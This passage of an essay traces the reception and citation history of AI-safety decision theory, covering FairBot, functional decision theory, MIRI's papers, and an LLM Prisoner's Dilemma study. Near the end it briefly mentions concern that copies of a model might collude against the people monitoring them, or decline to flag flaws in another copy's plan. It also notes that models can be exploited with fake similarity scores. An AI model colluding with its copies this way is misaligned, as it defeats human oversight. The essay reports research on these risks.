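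As in Tennenholtz's work, the players are the people who submit the policies, so a causal decision theorist could accept every theorem. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* thus clearly merges the two traditions, but little of it came specifically from safety decision theory. FairBot is not based on similarity, as the paper points out, and Hofstadter had published the central intuition by 1983. Without the safety researchers, the idea would still have been available, but probably no one would have combined it with neural networks so soon.

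### Language models that are told they are alike

The 2022 paper had left open where the measure of similarity would come from, and Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own*. They first had nine language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, telling each how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and reached full cooperation at a score between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80, but never at 100.

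The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, not the common good. As the score rose, more of them used Hofstadter's kind of argument. To describe this, Kundu's group defined an equilibrium in which a player who considers switching strategies expects the other to make the same switch with probability *b*. With Howard's payoffs, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting can then expect 3(1 − *b*) + *b*, or 3 − 2*b*, which is no better than the 2 from mutual cooperation if *b* is at least one half. The definition gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium when *b* is 0 and the choice of an agent facing its exact copy when *b* is 1.

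Decision theory from AI safety contributed very little directly to this paper. The paper presents its reasoning as evidential and mentions functional decision theory in a footnote, as the view that two agents' actions may be logically linked and not merely correlated. It draws mainly on Hofstadter, evidential decision theory and the work on similarity by Oesterheld's group.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity scores from the models' answers to standard sets of test questions. The choice of questions made almost no difference to how much the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores. A model that cooperates because of a meaningless score is easy to exploit, since anyone who supplies the score can tell the model that it is playing against itself.

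## Who cites safety decision theory

Kundu and colleagues studied cooperation between similar agents but mentioned functional decision theory only in a footnote. One paper may not be typical, but if safety decision theory has had a broad influence, many other papers should cite it, especially surveys on how AI systems cooperate. Some do, mostly by citing the FairBot paper, and usually as one example among several.

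### Why totals mislead

A paper's citation count depends heavily on how many people work on its subject, so it is an imperfect measure of the paper's reach. In an invented example, 200 papers a year study programs that read each other and 10,000 study learning agents. If a quarter of the first group cites one paper and 1 percent of the second group cites another, the first paper gains 50 citations a year and the second gains 100, even though the first matters far more to its own field.

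"Performative Prediction," LOLA, and Leibo and colleagues' paper on sequential social dilemmas are machine learning papers, the last two in reinforcement learning. Tennenholtz wrote for game theorists, and Yudkowsky and Soares for philosophers. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which uses data up to the end of 2023, AI safety research was growing fast but remained a tiny part of AI research. Decision theory is a small part of safety research.

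Older papers have also had more time to be cited, and Tennenholtz's article appeared ten years before the FairBot paper. Critch's paper on proofs of limited length circulated for three years before a journal published it under a different title, so a search for one title can miss citations of the other.

AI safety papers can be widely cited. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together?*, Google Scholar lists about 5,000 works that cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that describes safety problems in terms machine learning researchers already used. If those researchers rarely cite decision theory from AI safety, its association with AI safety is probably not the only reason.

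### Surveys of cooperation in AI

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because papers from large and small fields have to compete for space in the same reference list.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research program on AI that helps people and machines find ways to benefit one another. Seven of its eight authors worked at DeepMind. Two of its roughly 470 references, the FairBot paper and Critch's, are to safety decision theory. Both appear in a sentence about "more radically cooperative solution concepts", which cites Hofstadter for superrationality and four sources for program equilibrium: Tennenholtz, the FairBot paper, Critch and Craig Gentry's thesis on encryption. Gentry's thesis has no obvious connection to the subject and may have been cited by mistake.

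FairBot would have been more useful in Dafoe and colleagues' section on commitment. They explain that a player could solve the Prisoner's Dilemma by committing to cooperate if and only if the other player does. They add that one-sided conditional commitments are "typically much harder to construct" than unconditional ones, and discuss reputation, contracts and trusted hardware as ways to make commitments believable. FairBot is very nearly the conditional commitment they describe, and Critch had shown that a program with limited computing power can make such a commitment. The section cites Tennenholtz and Kalai's group but neither of the safety papers.

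Dafoe and colleagues evidently thought the proof-based work worth a mention, but they didn't build any of their agenda on it. Lack of contact doesn't explain this, since their acknowledgements thank Critch, Toby Ord, and Jan Leike, who had worked on reflective oracles.

Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) cite no safety decision theory among the roughly 155 references in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. They don't cite Tennenholtz either, so the omission is not specific to the safety work. Their subject is agents that learn, unlike the programs in a program game. But they do cite work on formal contracts between learning agents, so commitment was within their scope.

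The survey by Du and colleagues draws much more on academic lines of research. It divides the field into work on teams that share a reward and work on agents with mixed motives, and it relies on Leibo's 2017 paper for the idea of a social dilemma in which agents have to learn how to act. It also describes the Coin Game and how LOLA's inventors measured cooperation in it.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses safety decision theory more than the other surveys do and has the most safety researchers among its authors. Its 44 authors include the safety researchers Clifton and Oesterheld, as well as Foerster, Leibo and Conitzer. The survey uses the safety work for two purposes.

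Conflicts often arise because neither side can credibly promise to keep the peace, and AI systems that can inspect each other might be able to make such promises. Hammond and colleagues cite McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz for this idea, along with the FairBot paper, Critch's later work and Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent. They describe many of the results as "still very much theoretical". They are no more enthusiastic about opponent shaping, which nobody had successfully transferred to language models when they wrote.

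The second is what Hammond and colleagues call evidential reasoning, the old argument for cooperating with an opponent who thinks as you do. They consider it relevant because AI agents will often meet others based on the same model. They trace the argument to Hofstadter and Lewis, among others, and name evidential decision theory as the theory behind it. They don't mention functional decision theory in that discussion, although it also recommends cooperating with a copy of yourself.

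The survey then lists research that applies the argument to AI agents, including the FairBot paper and Bell's work on Newcomblike environments. FairBot is an odd choice because, as Oesterheld and his co-authors had themselves pointed out, it doesn't rely on similarity. The list also includes a 2016 paper by "Mayer", probably a misspelled reference to Meyer and colleagues' paper on underwater robots. If so, the survey credits the Munich engineers with an argument they had probably taken from Soares.

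The same survey makes more practical use of Leibo's work. In a 2024 test, groups of language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54 percent of the time. Hammond and colleagues connect this result to Leibo's sequential social dilemmas, in which agents respond to overuse by taking more themselves, but they have no comparable experiment to explain with FairBot.

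The table shows which founding works each survey cites.

| | Dafoe and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tennenholtz on program equilibrium** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **The FairBot paper** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **LOLA** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Leibo on sequential social dilemmas** | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Although the FairBot paper began as forum posts, it is cited here as often as the article that named program equilibrium. This suggests that people who write about program games now treat the proof-based approach as a normal part of the subject.

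The bottom row is less impressive than it looks, because Leibo co-wrote all three surveys. LOLA is a fairer comparison, since the first two surveys both cite it and none of its inventors worked on either. The FairBot paper's two appearances are not self-citations, because nobody who wrote it worked on any of the three surveys. However, Oesterheld helped write Hammond's survey, which may explain why it treats the subject at more length.

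The rest of safety decision theory is cited less. Neither Dafoe's survey nor Du's cites *Functional Decision Theory*, *Embedded Agency* or "Logical Induction", a MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They don't cite "Performative Prediction" either, but forecasts are mostly outside the scope of a survey of cooperation. The omission of functional decision theory is harder to explain by topic, since the Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the theory's main examples.

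Research has since moved toward language models, and *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses ordinary game theory to survey systems in which several models interact. It sorts these systems into cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive types. Cooperative agents maximize a measure of joint welfare, as when language models act as the project manager, architect and developer on a software team. For competitive agents, the survey uses the Nash equilibrium. This framework does not require logical dependence, because each player treats the other players' strategies as given.

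### Thirteen works that use it

Thirteen works that cite or discuss safety decision theory give some idea of who uses it and how. Eleven are papers or reports, and two are critiques that philosophers posted online. The works come from research on program games, learning agents and functional decision theory itself. They are a convenience sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

Five of the thirteen build on a result or a theory:

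- Critch's paper on proofs of limited length
- Critch, Dennis and Russell's paper on open-source game theory
- Duclaux and colleagues' paper on DUPOC and CUPOD
- Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agents
- *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020)

Six papers mention safety decision theory as background or for comparison: Oesterheld's on simulation, Todorov's on adjustable programs, the 2022 one on similarity, Kundu's on language models, and the surveys by Dafoe's and Hammond's groups. The two critiques are *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* and Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*.

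| Authors | Build on it | Mention it | Criticize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mainly safety researchers** | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| **Teams from both sides** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Philosophers** | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Ties to AI safety unclear** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Game theorists without safety ties** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Machine learning researchers without safety ties** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, filed under theoretical economics, is the only paper in the first column that may come from outside. It compares functional decision theory with causal and evidential decision theory and examines what the differences imply for the behavior of agents and people. It is also the only paper in the sample that builds on functional decision theory. Of the other four, three build on cooperation by proof, and the paper by Aryal's group builds on Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism.

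Of the eight works in the sample that cite the proof-based approach, three build on it, five mention it and none attacks it. Of the four that cite functional decision theory, one builds on it, one mentions it in a footnote and two reject it. A likely reason for the difference is that FairBot comes with a theorem that anyone can use without accepting a new account of rational choice. To accept functional decision theory, readers have to change their minds about what rationality requires.

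The zeros in the last two rows are weaker evidence than they appear. A sample that starts from known safety researchers and their subjects will easily miss an economist who cites FairBot once in an unrelated paper. Meyer and his colleagues would have belonged in the last row if they had cited Soares. Even so, if safety decision theory had strongly influenced game theory or machine learning, some prominent users should be easy to find.

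The sample also depends on very few people. Critch or Oesterheld wrote or co-wrote at least five of the thirteen works, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch in a sixth. Both publish in ordinary academic venues and cite the earlier safety work there. They seem to be responsible for much of the academic presence of cooperation by proof.

### How closed is the field?

Several larger studies have looked at AI safety as a whole. In *What holds AI safety together?*, a group of doctoral students in social science mapped co-authorship in 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The leading AI companies were surprisingly insular, and universities were more central. A small number of researchers with several affiliations connected the rest, often people who had moved between universities and industry in mid-career. Critch and Oesterheld have a similar role in the much smaller literature on program games.

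The students asked readers to check their data, and one reader objected that most of the 200 papers were ones that LessWrong and a few well-known safety researchers already considered important. Choosing papers this way could make the field look more tightly connected than it is, because papers by people outside those groups are less likely to be included.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) draws on a much broader sample of 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. The few links between the two were fragile because 5 percent of the papers accounted for more than 85 percent of them, according to the published version.

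This is good evidence that safety researchers mostly write with one another instead of with ethicists. It is only indirect evidence about citations, because people can cite authors they have never met. Dafoe's group cited the FairBot paper, though none of its members had written it. The evidence also compares safety with ethics, whereas the influence claim concerns game theorists and machine learning researchers.

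*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), groups papers that cite one another and maps the groups. The three areas are robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. Because decision theory is not among them, the study can't show how closed the citation network around it is. CSET did not present the three areas as a complete list of safety research, so the omission is not a judgment on decision theory's importance.

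### What citation indexes miss

In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) analyzed publications from 1995 to June 2025 using Scopus. Scopus is a reasonable choice for most fields, but it covers only journals, books and conferences, so it leaves out much of safety decision theory. For example, it has no entry for the LessWrong posts in which Dai proposed updateless decision theory and Slepnev described the forerunner of FairBot.

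A citation index may not record an academic paper's references to forum posts. Without those references, Aryal and colleagues' paper, for example, would seem to come entirely from the standard literature on planning for the worst case.

The indexes therefore make safety decision theory look less widely read than it is. But most of the readers they miss probably belong to the same community, since its members are the people who write on these forums. Suppose an index finds ten works that cite a theory, three of them by outsiders. Adding ninety forum posts, five of them by outsiders, would raise the total to 100 but lower the outsiders' share from 30 percent to 8 percent. These numbers are made up, but the real effect probably goes the same way. Counting forum posts would strengthen the case that the work matters to safety researchers much more than the case that it influenced anyone else.

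The exception is an outsider who reads a post and uses it without credit, as Meyer and colleagues apparently did. Others may have done the same and gone unnoticed because they paraphrased more thoroughly.

Criticism of functional decision theory is also easy to miss, and anyone who relied on an index might conclude that philosophers had never looked at the theory. Schwarz posted his objections on his own blog, and *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* appeared on LessWrong. The latter opens by observing that many people in the rationality community, the wider circle around LessWrong, take the theory very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. It also notes that academics had said little about the theory in public.

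Some people in the safety community think the two sides are asking different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academics' lack of interest to a disagreement about "what is the project of decision theory". If he is right, many philosophers don't cite the work because they consider it a different subject, not because they have found a mistake in it. Schwarz, at least, had read it closely and also thought it was wrong.

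## How conferences and journals received the work

A philosophy journal had asked Schwarz to referee Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory, so he had read it closely. He recommended that they make major revisions and resubmit it. But the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one earlier revision.

Other papers from the same community did better, and several have appeared at leading conferences. Academics have still been slow to take up the work, perhaps because its authors seldom submitted it, because referees rejected the ideas, or because referees accepted them only after someone had restated them in terms familiar to a journal's or conference's usual readers. All three happened to some extent, but restatement best explains which papers were accepted.

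### Where the papers appeared

The texts that introduced the three main versions of safety decision theory never appeared in a journal, and neither did *Embedded Agency*. The more mathematical work has a much better publication record. In computer science, a paper at a selective conference counts for about as much as a journal article, though a workshop paper counts for less.

| Work | Main contribution | Where it appeared |
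|---|---|---|
| **Dai on updateless decision theory** | A decision theory | LessWrong, 2009 |
| **Yudkowsky on timeless decision theory** | A decision theory | MIRI report, 2010 |
| **The FairBot paper** | Theorems about programs | Workshop at AAAI, a general AI conference, 2014 |
| **Fallenstein's group on reflective oracles** | Theorems about programs | Logic, Rationality, and Interaction, 2015 |
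| **Leike's group on the grain of truth** | Theorems about learning agents | Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), 2016 |
| **Yudkowsky and Soares on functional decision theory** | A decision theory | Online preprint, 2017 |
| **"Logical Induction"** | Theorems about probability | Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, 2017 (short version) |
| **Critch on proofs of limited length** | Theorems about programs | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 |
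| **Oesterheld on simulation** | Theorems about programs | *Theory and Decision*, 2019 |
| **"Cheating Death in Damascus"** | A decision theory | *Journal of Philosophy*, 2020 |
| **Bell and colleagues** | Theorems about learning agents | NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, 2021 |
| **Oesterheld's group on honest forecasts** | Theorems about forecasts | UAI, 2023 |
| ***Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*** | Theorems and experiments on similar agents | NeurIPS, 2023 |

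Journals, conferences and workshops accepted ten of the works covered here. Of these, only "Cheating Death in Damascus" defends a decision theory. The rest mostly prove theorems, which a referee can check without deciding whether it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

Researchers also framed their papers for the readers they hoped to reach. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, the workshop version of the FairBot paper by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, uses Tennenholtz's term "program equilibrium" in its title. Its abstract begins with the point that game theory often neglects what real agents know about one another, then describes a way to achieve cooperation at a Nash equilibrium. Newcomb's problem appears only near the end of the introduction.

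Bell and colleagues say in their abstract that research on reinforcement learning has largely ignored Newcomb-like problems, then state what a common type of learning algorithm can and cannot converge to. The abstract of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* begins with machine learning agents that fail to cooperate, and credits Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with the idea of letting agents read each other's code. It mentions neither MIRI nor Newcomb's problem.

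By 2023, major conferences were accepting this kind of work. Oesterheld co-wrote papers that appeared that year at AAAI, IJCAI, UAI and NeurIPS, according to ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers.

### What philosophers objected to

Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he made an exception for this one. Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia, and he wanted to explain why their theory was having trouble in academia and why he thought it was wrong.

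One of his counterexamples concerns a man deciding whether to have children. The man is certain that children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man might well never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Under the theory he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and his choice cannot change that.

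The philosopher William MacAskill gave a more violent example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but you can see a bomb in it that will burn you to death. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. If she had expected you to take the left-hand box, she would not have put a bomb in it.

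A functional agent compares the two possible outputs of its decision function:

- If the output is "right", it almost certainly pays $100.
- If the output is "left", it pays nothing, and dies only if the predictor has made a mistake.

"Left" is therefore better for anyone who values their life at less than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this answer is plainly wrong, because the agent can see that the mistake has already happened. The disagreement is much the same as the one over Dai's coin toss, where only $100 was at stake.

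The *Journal of Philosophy* nevertheless published "Cheating Death in Damascus", in which Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defend functional decision theory, so academic philosophy is not closed to the theory. They built the paper around an example philosophers already knew, Gibbard and Harper's man who tries to escape Death. Levinstein's training and the familiar example probably helped, but two papers with different referees are far too few to show why the outcomes differed.

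### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker run by staff of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, commissioned the most detailed published assessment of MIRI's mathematics. It was considering a grant to MIRI and had trouble judging the research, so it asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the results, though one was still confidential and went only to insiders. Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

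Four of the five results concerned *logical uncertainty*, or how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. The other concerned systems that reason about programs like themselves. Neither subject is decision theory itself, but both are relevant to functional decision theory, which requires an agent to reason about its own program's output.

The selection of five also left out the work closest to game theory, the FairBot paper and *Reflective Oracles*. Open Philanthropy had asked for results by newer staff, partly to avoid conflicts of interest over older work with Christiano, who co-wrote both papers and was one of the advisers.

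Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five reviews by outsiders and four by advisers. None of the reviewers gave a numerical score. Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, and asked the advisers how promising the work was compared with other approaches to safe AI.

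| Paper | Outside estimates of difficulty | Advisers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| **"Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL"** | About 20 people in the world could start at once, and would need well under a year | "Fairly typical"; "Less promising than usual" |
| **"Inductive Coherence"** | None given | Between "No special claim to relevance" and "Less promising than usual" |
| **"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"** | A couple of weeks for an expert, plus a month or two to write up properly; a day or two for a competent graduate student | "Less promising than usual" or "No special claim to relevance" |

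The first paper got the best reception. HOL is a logic used in proof-checking software. The paper shows how a program can approve a new version of itself that will in turn approve another, for any chosen number of steps. Each extra step requires a stronger assumption, for much the same reason that PrudentBot needs PA+1 as well as PA. The outside reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and thought the paper was exceptionally well written, but noted that nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program.

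One adviser thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but still felt "really unexcited" about it as safety research. The adviser argued that future AI systems would probably rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

"Inductive Coherence" describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The first outside reviewer had several objections:

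- It was unclear why the properties the authors had chosen were the right ones.
- The program was hopelessly slow, with a running time that grew doubly exponentially.
- Someone who had to stop it early probably couldn't tell how close its current estimate was to the final one.

After a quick look at two or three other MIRI papers, the same reviewer said the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area. The other outside reviewer wanted natural examples where the method did better than earlier methods, and pointed to related work on the complexity of proofs that the paper didn't cite.

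The third paper had the worst reviews. It concerns forecasters who wait longer and longer to learn the outcomes of their predictions, for example because a computer has to finish ever longer calculations. One outside reviewer found errors that looked fixable in the proof of the main result, and said the paper should have used the existing framework for learning with delays. The other thought that the setting was too general to be useful and that the conclusions added very little to what was already known.

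Open Philanthropy summed up the reviewed work, apart from the HOL paper, as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years that it had considered. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

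### How MIRI replied

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) answered the reviews point by point. He agreed that neither of the two papers on logical uncertainty was very interesting alone, but wrote that they were valuable for showing that two reasonable ways of assigning probabilities to mathematics were hard to combine, which had led to the more powerful method in "Logical Induction". He also admitted that one proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

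He had a good answer to one technical criticism. A reviewer had asked why the authors didn't simply use a standard method that trusts each forecaster according to its record so far. Soares replied that the paper already contained an example designed to defeat that method. A version with made-up numbers shows how it works:

1. Someone tosses a fair coin once for each run of predictions, and every outcome in the run matches that toss. Nobody sees the outcomes until the run is over. The runs have 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 predictions.
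2. Suppose that the last toss is heads. A forecaster who always predicts heads has been wrong at most 111 times, so its total squared error is at most 111.
3. A forecaster who always says 50 percent is doing as well as anyone can. But its squared error is 0.25 each time, or about 278 in total.
4. The standard method therefore trusts the first forecaster, and predicts heads almost with certainty for the next run, which is just another fair toss.

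The reviewer had missed this, perhaps partly because of the paper's presentation. Soares accepted that its notation was stranger than necessary because "we aren't natives to this subfield".

His broader defense was that MIRI deliberately looked for problems that didn't suit established fields. He described its best results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches", such as the use of Löb's theorem in game theory. He said such problems were often "an awkward fit for academia", which was one reason to have a nonprofit work on them.

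Yudkowsky had gone further in an email that Soares published with his reply. He expected the most useful safety ideas to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." If so, how hard a result was to obtain is a poor measure of its value. However, trivial results look simple too, and outsiders can't use Yudkowsky's argument to tell them from useful ones.

Before the reviews began, Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions, which were mostly right, according to MIRI. He did expect a lukewarm response, but he gave the HOL paper only a 10 percent chance of a good reception from outside reviewers, half the chance he gave "Inductive Coherence". He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delays incorrect, but a reviewer said the proof didn't establish that result.

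A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main reason was a very positive review of "Logical Induction" by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. On balance, the advisers' opinions still left the funder skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research might be extremely valuable.

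### Few submissions

The slow uptake was partly the community's own choice. According to Dai, Yudkowsky held back timeless decision theory partly to see whether anyone else could work it out. Dai recalls that nobody at MIRI's predecessor came very close before he posted his own version. By the time Yudkowsky released a paper, people had been discussing the theory for some time on a forum that few academics read.

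Many of the others saw little need for journals. In a forum exchange from about 2017, Dai argued that peer review takes a lot of time and may not bring a result much more attention from the people who could build on it. He said that Drescher, Christiano and researchers at MIRI hadn't tried very hard to publish in academia. A former contributor to MIRI's mathematics replied that he had once thought of peer review as "nice but not necessary for progress", but now advised researchers to "join the academic conversation on their terms", ideally in journals.

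Dai was not persuaded. MIRI had taken part in a conference in Cambridge two years earlier, and judging by Google Scholar, no academic had picked up the ideas presented there. He also worried that if the community became more like academia, it might lose its ability to think of things academics had missed.

Two years was probably too short a test, since Critch's and Oesterheld's journal articles came out in 2019 and the NeurIPS papers came out later. But safety researchers wrote or co-wrote all of these papers, so they don't refute Dai's complaint that academics weren't developing the ideas themselves.

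### Rejected or restated?

The authors submitted some of the work, and referees were often unenthusiastic. *Functional Decision Theory* was rejected, and MIRI had also received reviews from IJCAI, a major AI conference, before the Open Philanthropy process began. Soares expected outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" to react the same way. He thought they would find the paper well written and the mathematics correct, but would say it wasn't clear that the mathematics was hard, what problem it solved or how anyone would apply it.

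Referees with those complaints failed to see the point of the idea more than they rejected it. Most of the outside reviewers in 2016 reacted the same way. But Schwarz and MacAskill understood what functional decision theory was for and thought it gave wrong answers. Rejection of the ideas therefore explains the work's reception better in philosophy than in computer science.

Restating the work seems to have helped, as one would expect if referees mainly failed to see its point. The HOL paper, which impressed its reviewers most, had already appeared at a conference on theorem-proving software and, as Soares recalled, left out the AI motivation entirely. He had also offered Open Philanthropy the paper on the grain of truth, which starts from a well-known problem in economics. He gave it at least a 40 percent chance of a good reception, more than he gave any of the four papers that went to reviewers.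 Open Philanthropy didn't review it, but UAI accepted it that year.

This explanation has two problems. Many of the successful papers also had an author with an established academic reputation, such as Conitzer, Grosse or Foerster, and a good co-author may improve a paper in ways unrelated to its vocabulary. More importantly, restating an idea often replaced it with a different one. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, for example, published a theorem about proofs of limited length rather than an argument for cooperating with one's copy. "Cheating Death in Damascus" is the only clear case of a leading journal publishing the decision theory itself.

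Dai later suggested a more basic reason why others took little interest, writing in 2026 that it seemed "such a fluke" that decision theory had become a central concern in AI safety. He noted that people at AI companies, where Yudkowsky has less influence, seemed to have little interest in decision theory, and that academic philosophers showed little interest in updateless decision theory. Before seeing Yudkowsky's hints, Dai had been interested in both AI safety and decision theory without connecting them, and had accepted the standard view that a rational player defects.

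Another safety researcher disagreed and expected that such ideas would have caught on anyway once people thought seriously about digital minds. The researcher said the subject comes up fairly often in conversations with safety staff at AI companies, usually ones about whether copies of a model might collude against the people monitoring them.

Little of that discussion has been published. A participant who searched the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI for the phrase "decision theory" found one result on Anthropic's site and none on OpenAI's. The result was a paper that tested whether language models take one box in Newcomb's problem, since a model that does might avoid pointing out flaws in a plan written by another copy of itself. The paper's passage on decision theory cites two Alignment Forum posts.
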